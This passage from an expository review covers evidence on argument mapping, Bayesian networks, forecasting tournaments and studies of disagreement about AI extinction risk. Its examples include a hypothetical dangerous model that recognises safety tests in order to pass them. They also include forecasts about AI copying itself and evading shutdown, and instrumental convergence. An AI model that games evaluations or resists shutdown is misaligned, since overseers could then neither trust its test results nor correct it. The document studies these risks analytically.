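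That ratio is uncertain because the studies behind it were small. *Two Dependent Groups*, a guide to data from one of them, gives group sizes of 7 to 39. The Princeton students improved much more on the LSAT than the students in those studies. Their harder texts and individual feedback may explain the difference, but so may the kind of student who applies for a semester of mapping philosophy papers.

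A decade of further research has not settled the question. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, which usually lack random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Nine assessed students by the maps they made, which can show that students have learned to draw maps but not that they reason better without one. The review concluded that mapping could well be effective in limited, controlled teaching settings, but that small samples and inconsistent measures made it hard to generalise.

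In work by Dwyer and colleagues, cited in the review, students who made either a map or a hierarchical outline remembered more than students who only summarised the text. The benefit may come from setting out which claims support which, whether in a diagram or an outline.

### Software for groups

The intelligence agencies wanted methods that teams could use on live problems. In 2016, IARPA invited proposals for CREATE, a programme for combining structured techniques with crowdsourcing. George Mason, Syracuse, Monash and Melbourne universities led the four teams that won contracts, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches CREATE program*. The University of Melbourne's *Making big sense of big data* describes a project of four and a half years, but IARPA ended the programme in February 2020, earlier than planned.

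IARPA's targets for the quality of reasoning rose from an effect size of 0.25 in the first phase to 1.0 in the third. It also arranged an independent experiment to test all four systems. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) reports that the experiment relied on volunteers who received little compensation, and that so many dropped out of every group that the testers stopped early without any useful data. Most of the remaining evidence comes from each team's evaluation of its own system.

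Van Gelder helped to lead the Melbourne team, whose platform, SWARM, is built around rival analyses rather than argument maps. According to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, between 5 and 50 people work on a problem together online. Some write competing analyses, while others comment, add sources or edit, and the group votes for the best analysis. Professional analysts who used this technique, called Contending Analyses, online wrote much better-reasoned reports than they did with their usual methods. Hunt Lab, which built SWARM, reports that it was the only system to reach the programme's second phase, but this is weak evidence about mapping because it reflects the success of the whole package.

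In spring 2020, about 100 Australian researchers also spent three weeks using SWARM to analyse ways to relax COVID-19 restrictions, and sent their report to the health minister. IARPA cites this as an example of the programme's value. The exercise shows that a large group can produce a report quickly, but no second group worked on the same question without SWARM, so it doesn't show whether SWARM improved the analysis.

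The Monash team's system, BARD, goes beyond mapping an argument by turning it into a Bayesian network. In the network, each box represents something uncertain, each arrow shows that one thing directly affects another, and a table gives the probability of each outcome for every combination of causes. Once people fill in the tables, the software applies Bayes' rule throughout the network.

The argument about safety tests could become a network with three boxes, for whether the model is dangerous, whether it recognises the test and whether it passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models are dangerous and that 60% of all models recognise the test. A dangerous model passes 95% of the time if it recognises the test and 20% of the time if it doesn't, while a safe model always has a 95% chance of passing. A dangerous model then passes 65% of the time overall (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2),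 and a pass lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to 7%. If testers disguised the test so well that only 10% of models recognised it, a pass would lower the probability to 3%. The network can therefore be used to calculate the effect of disguising the test, which appeared in the map as an objection to claim 2.

BARD also has each member work alone on a step, such as choosing the boxes or drawing the arrows, before seeing what the others have done. Members then discuss and revise their work, and a facilitator can combine it into a joint report. The procedure is a version of the Delphi method, in which people exchange anonymous judgements over several rounds to reduce the influence of forceful individuals.

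To test the system, the BARD team randomly divided 256 people into 25 teams that used BARD and 58 individuals who used Google's office software. The individuals also had lessons in calculating probabilities by hand. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three problems that involved common reasoning mistakes. One was failing to lower the probability of one cause after learning that another explains the evidence. For example, a wet lawn makes both rain and a sprinkler more likely, but learning that it rained should return the sprinkler to its original probability. Another was mishandling overlapping evidence, much as ACH users did when they counted two perfectly correlated facts separately.

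Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for specific observations, such as noticing that one source was more reliable than another. The BARD teams scored higher than the individuals on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. These are very large differences, but about half the participants in each condition had left by the end.

But the experiment compared teams with individuals. A team of five has five chances of including someone who is good at probability, whatever software it uses. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that groups using ordinary software could have done as well, but did not test this. An earlier experiment gives better evidence for the networks because everyone worked alone. People using BARD scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than those given a word processor and general advice on reasoning. The difference was 1.4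 standard deviations when the researchers counted only the answers and not the written justifications. Some of the gain may have come from BARD's report templates, but building a network probably helps people calculate probabilities.

In the main experiment, the problems supplied the necessary probabilities. *Individuals vs. BARD* compares a network to a calculator, which gives the right answer if people enter the right numbers. If someone thinks 50% of models are dangerous and otherwise accepts the figures above, a pass leaves that person at 41%, while someone who started at 10% ends at 7%. Both have calculated correctly, but they can't use the network to choose the starting figure.

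### Does mapping make people fairer to the other side?

Few of these studies tested whether people become fairer to arguments they dislike. When people read arguments in ordinary prose, their bias against the ones they dislike is large. Deans-Browne and Singmann asked Americans to rate good and bad arguments about political claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." The good arguments gave relevant evidence, while the bad ones relied on flaws such as circular reasoning or appeals to popularity. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that people rated the good arguments higher, but that whether they agreed with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did.

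In another of their experiments, some left-wing and right-wing arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions. Each side still gave higher marks to the version that ended with the conclusion it favoured. A map of either version would show that some of its evidence opposed the conclusion, so mapping might help people avoid this kind of mistake.

*Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, by Cullen and Sharma, describes a small pilot that is the most direct test. They recruited people online and randomly gave them an argument for a wall on the southern US border, either as prose or as a map with the same content. Opponents of the wall rated the argument less intelligent than supporters did when they read it as prose, but among people who read the map, earlier opinion of the wall did not predict the rating. Opponents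 rated the argument 0.63 standard deviations higher as a map than as prose.

Cullen and Sharma also tested a jumbled map, with the boxes in the wrong places, to see whether the real map helped simply because it looked clever. The jumbled map contained no argument, yet supporters of the wall gave it an average of 4.8 for intelligence and opponents gave it 3.6. It produced about the same bias as the prose, so the benefit of the real map seems to have come from its structure.

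This is encouraging but weak evidence. Cullen and Sharma examined several outcomes and subgroups, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance. They planned to repeat the experiment with other topics, but there seems to be no published replication. Participants read a finished map rather than building one, so the study can't show whether people would map an opponent's argument fairly. It also had no independent measure of the argument's quality, so opponents who saw the map may have judged the argument more accurately or merely more generously.

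Other claims that mapping reduces bias have less support. *Argument Mapper* (2017) describes a tool designed to help intelligence analysts avoid confirmation bias and several other errors. An evaluation with 16 analysts found the tool easy to use and understand, but this does not show that it reduces bias. A related experiment with 212 people found no evidence that adding a summary of the arguments to an online debate helped them recall points against their own view.

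In a series of experiments on informal reasoning, Perkins (2019) found that a short course greatly increased students' attention to opposing arguments, which they usually neglected. But noticing an opposing argument is only the first step, and lessons about argument can backfire. In one experiment with 84 people, a text explaining that good arguments need more than facts reduced bias towards their own side among people already skilled at argument, but increased it among the rest.

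Cullen and Sharma think they got this result because following an argument in prose overloads people, who then judge their own simplified version of it, shaped by their existing opinions. If so, a map could prevent this misreading, but it would do much less for readers who understand a premise and think it is false.

Ruth and Tomas could agree on every box and line in the map about safety tests and still disagree about claim 4. Ruth might give it 80% because she expects a dangerous model to plan ahead, and Tomas might give it 20% because he expects one to be clumsy and inconsistent. If both gave claim 2 90%, the first reason would have a 72% chance of holding by her estimates and 18% by his. Mapping software often lets users draw a thicker line for a stronger reason, but users choose the thickness themselves.

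The classroom tests could not have detected better judgement about contested AI risk claims. A student can answer an LSAT question about what an argument assumes without knowing whether the assumption is true, and the Princeton grader marked how well students presented and understood the arguments, not whether they were right to accept them. Researchers could test whether mapping changes such judgements by randomly assigning people on both sides of a dispute to map an argument or outline it in prose, and having them rate each premise before and after. Even if the ratings converged, researchers would need premises already known to be true or false to tell whether the new ratings were better.

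## Forecasting tournaments: probabilities scored against outcomes

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for real events, and the organisers score them once they know what happened. Competitors can use an evidence matrix, an argument map or no method at all, because the organisers score only the probabilities. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues argue in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that such contests show which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics.

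The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It was one of five university teams that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by IARPA. One early question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could change their answers at any time.

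Suppose Ruth gave Berlusconi's departure 30% for the first 60 days of a 100-day question and 80% for the last 40, and he left. The squared gap between her forecast and the outcome is 0.49 for each early day and 0.04 for each later one, so her Brier score, the average over all 100 days, is 0.31. If she had stayed at 30%, her score would have been 0.49. The project used Brier's original version, which adds the squared gap for the event not happening and so doubles her score to 0.62. On that scale the worst score is 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

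Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If Ruth believes an event is 70% likely, her expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better, is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%. A rubric has no such penalty for exaggeration.

Even good forecasters can do badly on a single question. In September 2011 the project's forecasters estimated the chance that government forces would be involved in a lethal clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the share of four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered the figure as time passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

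Forecasters must answer many questions before skill can be distinguished from this kind of luck. If a type of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% will beat one who always says 60% by an average of only 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. Both would have to answer about 340 independent questions before that difference was twice its standard error.

### What an hour of training did

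In the first year of the tournament described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to a course in probability, a course in scenarios or no training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to work in a team of up to 25. Each course took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions.

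Both courses improved accuracy. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training for four years, during which it never took more than an hour. Trained people's Brier scores were 6 to 12% better than those of untrained people, depending on the year. In the first year, the average fell from 0.42 without training to 0.38 with the course in probability. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the eventual outcome 56% instead of 54%. This is a small gain, but it came from under an hour's work and lasted for months. (Chang and colleagues counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions, so the estimate could be slightly off if training affected who kept going.)

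The scenario course closely resembled the training that intelligence agencies already used. Its 11% gain in the first year is some of the better evidence that such training can improve accuracy on real questions. But unlike ACH, the course also taught people to make their probabilities sum to 100%.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used. Those who cited a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases, made more accurate forecasts. Citing political knowledge, such as the preferences of powerful people, was not clearly linked to accuracy. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so this doesn't prove that comparison classes caused the gain. The result does fit the UK trial, where ACH users mostly ignored the population shares that would have helped them.

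Chang and colleagues apply the idea to the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. About 13% of all countries, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The researchers found no sign that American analysts had considered such figures before calling Iraqi weapons programmes highly probable. An analyst could fairly reply that Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and that countries with a similar history made a better comparison. But a person who already expects a certain answer may choose the comparison class that gives it.

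### Teams, selection and practice

Teamwork had a larger effect than training. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, on the scale from 0 to 2, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
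| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Team members shared news and criticised one another's reasons, and those who commented more were more accurate. The teams had also received extra instruction in teamwork, so the benefit did not come from conversation alone.

The superforecasters were the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, 60 people whom the project placed in five elite teams. In the second year they pulled further ahead, though they should have slipped back towards the average if luck had put them at the top. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report this pattern two years in a row. But the project did not leave a random half of the top performers in ordinary teams, so we can't separate the effect of selection from that of working together. The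 superforecasters also tried harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the project's forecasters, found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy.

Experience alone did little to improve accuracy. Forecasters who returned for another year without training were no more accurate than untrained newcomers, and in the third year they were slightly less accurate. The project showed everyone their scores, so its data can't isolate the effect of feedback, but a year of feedback was clearly not enough to replace an hour of training.

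The project won the tournament by averaging its forecasters' answers, with more weight on better forecasters and newer forecasts, then moving the average closer to 0 or 100%. This last step makes sense when forecasters have different information. Suppose three forecasters start at even odds and each reaches 70% from an independent piece of evidence. Their average is 70%, but Bayes' rule applied to all three pieces gives 93%. If all three had read the same article, 70% would be right. A panel of AI researchers who rely on the same few experiments should therefore not move its average closer to 0 or 100%.

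### How precise a probability should be

In 1961 the American military chiefs privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of succeeding. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), who tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether vague language also loses useful information. They rounded each of 888,328 of the project's forecasts, on 380 questions, to the middle of a broader category. The table shows how much this worsened the average Brier score.

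| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven official terms, from "remote" to "almost certain" | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Low, medium and high | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Likely or unlikely | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The largest percentages look dramatic because superforecasters' errors were often tiny. A superforecaster who gives a 2% chance to something that does not happen scores 0.0004 on the scale from 0 to 1. Rounding 2% to 25%, the middle of "unlikely", raises the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as high. The official terms do better than equal bands because they have narrow categories at each end of the probability scale, where superforecasters gain most from precision.

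Grouping most people's forecasts into seven well-chosen categories loses little accuracy, but grouping them into three loses a good deal. Superforecasters could reliably use about 11 categories on average, far fewer than one for every percentage point. Less skilled forecasters were often overconfident at the extremes, and rounding their forecasts of under 15% or over 85% slightly improved the typical score. Training and teamwork helped people use finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

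The researchers did the rounding themselves, so the study doesn't show what would happen if forecasters had to think in categories from the start. But it weakens the common objection that numbers give only an illusion of rigour, at least for forecasts about the next few months.

### Splitting a question into parts

Forecasters often break a hard question into easier ones. To estimate how many cups of coffee Londoners drink in a year, someone might multiply the city's population by the average number of cups a day and by 365. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected this to help mainly with extreme and uncertain quantities. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, breaking problems down had improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind but not on six others. In their own experiments, with 280 people and 10 problems, it again helped with extreme and uncertain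 quantities.

The benefit of splitting an estimate into parts and multiplying them depends on whether the errors cancel. If three parts are each wrong by a factor of 2 in random directions, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess that might be wrong by a factor of 100, but worse than one that is accurate to within a factor of 2. If all three errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 8. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* similarly warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

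Probabilities can't be wildly too large the way a guess about coffee can, so these results don't transfer directly to yes-or-no questions. The blogger niplav reviewed the research on such questions in *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* and cites several critics who think multiplying probabilities reliably gives answers that are too low. Small errors can cause this. If an event needs five steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, its probability is 59%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% will reach 33%. The answer will also be too low if the event could happen without one of the steps.

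Splitting a question by whether a related event happens has better support. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by splitting them this way. For example, someone might think a bill has a 60% chance of reaching a vote this year, and that the government has an 80% chance of surviving if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The government's overall chance of survival is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. The split answers were more accurate, and more consistent when students repeated the test.

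This kind of calculation covers every case, and random errors in the figures partly cancel. If each of the three figures is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the result will typically be wrong by about 9. But a consistent bias grows, so someone who favours the government and sets all three figures 10 points too high will get 75%, which is 15 points too high.

The way a scorer splits a question can also raise or lower the estimate. Breaking an event into a long chain of necessary steps tends to lower its estimated probability, while listing many ways it could happen tends to raise it through the unpacking effect. A scorer who wants a particular answer could choose the split that produces it, so it is useful to do the calculation both ways and explain the difference.

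### AI forecasters catch up

Until recently these findings were about people, but AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. It scores each yes-or-no question by the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the eventual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. With that lead, if the professionals gave the outcome a 70% probability, the bots would typically give it 57%.

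In spring 2026 the professionals' lead over the bots was only 1.25 points, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, which is like the difference between 70% and 69.8%. Neither lead was statistically significant, but a close contest on so few questions can't show that the teams were exactly equal. The spring data, from 99 shared questions, were consistent with anything from a professional lead of nearly 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

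The conditions probably favoured the professionals. In the spring contest, they had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half. The bot team's answer combined its members' separate forecasts, which worked only when the members were good forecasters. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Other results are consistent with this but harder to interpret. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its test. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks questions into sub-questions. It also searches for news and combines several models, so its success can't be attributed to splitting questions alone.

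The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to adjust for the change in questions. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. It also suggests that AI systems may copy the betting-market prices they can see, and notes that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* adds that 442 of the 527 entrants on the test scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to win a tournament, but it is impossible when a claim has no market.

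These objections do not apply equally to the Metaculus contests, in which the professionals answered new questions as a group and the bots could not see their forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his claim of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Cheap, skilled AI forecasters could let researchers compare methods on thousands of questions instead of a few hundred, but questions about 2100 would still take just as long to resolve.

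### From next month to the next century

Researchers have since asked superforecasters about AI risk, but the Good Judgment Project's results can't show whether superforecasters' skill at short-range forecasting extends to such questions. In the data Friedman and colleagues used, the average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, and they say their results do not cover forecasts several years ahead.

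There are good reasons to expect some of the skill to carry over. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe research showing that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, and find that intelligence consistently predicts accuracy. Intelligence, open-mindedness and the habit of looking for comparison classes should be useful at any range. The superforecasters' lead over trained teams was also larger in the first week of a question, when they could not rely on late news, than in the last week (0.15 against 0.09). Anyone who doubts that any of this skill matters for forecasts about 2100 has to explain why the advantage would disappear.

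Sceptics can answer that even a few months made forecasting much harder. Superforecasters' average score was 0.07 in the last week but 0.25 in the first. Untrained people working alone began at 0.46, close to the 0.5 that anyone can get on yes-or-no questions by always saying 50%. If accuracy keeps falling at longer range, good forecasters may end up doing little better than bad ones. Superforecasters' skill also came partly from updating often, which is little help to someone who needs a reliable answer now about events decades away.

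Some habits that win tournaments could mislead forecasters about long-term risks. Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in its spring contest resolved as "no", so this is good advice for questions about the next few months. Over 75 years, however, small chances add up. An event with a constant 0.1% chance every three months has a 26% chance of happening, while one with a 1% chance every three months has a 95% chance. Yet if the true figure is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% loses less than 0.0001 per short-range question on average, so no realistic tournament could distinguish that forecaster from one who says 0.1%.

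The scoring rule also fails to reward honest forecasts about extinction. *Forecasters What Do They Know* points out that a forecaster who predicts extinction can never collect a reward for being right. Anyone who cares only about the score should therefore say 0%, even if they believe the chance is 20%.

The findings that rest on arithmetic apply most safely to long-range questions about AI risk. Averaging several people's probabilities gives a Brier score no worse than the average of their individual scores, whether the question resolves next month or in 2100. Precise numbers also let us see where two people disagree. A forecaster's short-range record is weaker support, because it can't show that 5% is a better estimate than 20% for a catastrophe this century. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people about events one, five and ten years away, then checking whether those who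 do best at one range also do best at the next.

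## Studies of people who disagree about AI risk

Tetlock and other forecasting researchers later brought superforecasters together with AI risk specialists to see whether either group could persuade the other about dangers, even though nobody will be able to score their forecasts for decades.

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They spent four months on questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, making their own forecasts and refining them with teammates in four stages. The organisers rewarded persuasive written reasons as well as accuracy.

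Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but the gap was widest for AI. Neither group materially changed the other's views.

The organisers also asked people to predict one another's forecasts, as a stand-in for accuracy about 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the top fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The essay suggests that the good predictors understood their opponents' arguments best.

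A simpler explanation may be that people assume others think as they do. If most people in a group put the risk at about 1%, someone whose own estimate is 0.5% will predict the group's answers well and someone at 20% will predict them badly, even if neither has understood anybody's argument.

### How the short-range AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

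| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four rows reflect one surprise, the speed at which language models improved, so multiplying their ratios would be the double counting described earlier. The product, about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' outlook, is therefore much too high. Even a fair figure would apply only to the experts' view of AI progress, which is one part of their case for extinction.

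The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the experts also expected rapid change in areas other than AI, where progress was slower. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. They may have been right to expect fast progress in AI because they knew more about it, or because they expect technology in general to move fast.

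Individuals in both groups were much more accurate than members of the public, but they were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose forecasts for 2100 were more credible, but accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. With only 38 questions, luck affects the accuracy scores a lot, which could hide a modest correlation. So far, the accuracy results give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

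### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

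The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics", who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good written reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them. Because participants were chosen for their disagreement, the results can't show how common either view is.

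The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Sceptics read essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

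The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news, or show whether looking for cruxes worked better than ordinary conversation.

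The gap remained when participants were asked about AI killing most people, which would be easier than killing everyone. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

### Understanding without agreement

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. They also expected people to solve the problem of controlling AI, and thought 2100 was too soon for AI to become that dangerous. When concerned participants summarised the sceptics' case, they made most of the same points.

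Concerned participants stressed the speed of AI progress, companies' incentives to hurry and the lack of a known way to make an advanced AI share human aims. They also relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI achieve almost any goal. The sceptics' summaries covered all these points.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out, however, that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission may mean little, because only one concerned participant seems to have put the point that way in the survey. But the researchers made the comparison themselves. A stricter test would have judges read unsigned summaries and guess which side had written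 each.

The two sides did understand each other well enough to disagree about specific things. Both thought an AI could have goals that made human extinction useful or acceptable, but they differed on how likely this was. One sceptic compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens without trying to kill every one in the wild. In response to proposals for AI with limited goals, a concerned participant argued that somebody would eventually build one with an unlimited goal, and that the limited systems might be too weak to stop it. Neither argument includes a probability, and neither side could point to a case that settled the matter.

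### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all resolving by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and what they would consider the risk from AI to be if that happened. The researchers used those answers to calculate what each person's risk estimate should be after a "no".

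Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one, so if it didn't, she should lower her estimate to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

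The value of information is the amount by which the answer should improve her forecast, on average, by her own lights. If *p* is her old probability and *q* her new one, the improvement from one answer is

*q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With base-10 logarithms, this is 0.0080 for a "yes" and 0.0027 for a "no". Their average, weighted 35% and 65%, is 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217 for her, so this crux has about 2.1% of the value of perfect knowledge. That was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

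The percentage understates the crux's importance because the logarithmic measure scales roughly with the square of the change in her estimate, so small changes count for very little. She expects the crux to move her estimate by 5.6 percentage points on average, about a sixth of the 32 points the oracle would move it.

A low starting estimate also limits how much people can expect to change their minds. If someone with consistent beliefs puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, they can think there is at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. If they thought the chance was higher, the average of their possible future estimates would be above their current one, and they should raise their estimate now.

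The table shows six of the cruxes, with each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no". Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row are not always exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
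| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI beats a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
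| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This question is sensible because a respected colleague who changes position has probably seen something important, but it is a poor crux because it doesn't identify what that would be. The two groups would also respond differently to the same change of mind. If the safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group would be much less worried too, but the median sceptic's view would not change at all.

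### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer, so the researchers also calculated a "value of discrimination", the expected change in the disagreement between them, for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question, in the table's first row, was about a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the pairs.

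In the middle-ranked pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22%, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On their logarithmic measure, the question reduces the disagreement by about 5%.

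Almost all of the convergence between Yael and Blake would come from the case where several years of progress went by without these abilities appearing, which would make Yael worry less. If the abilities did appear, Yael would worry more and Blake would hardly react, so the gap would grow. The two mainly disagree about what would follow from such abilities, which a test for the abilities can't settle.

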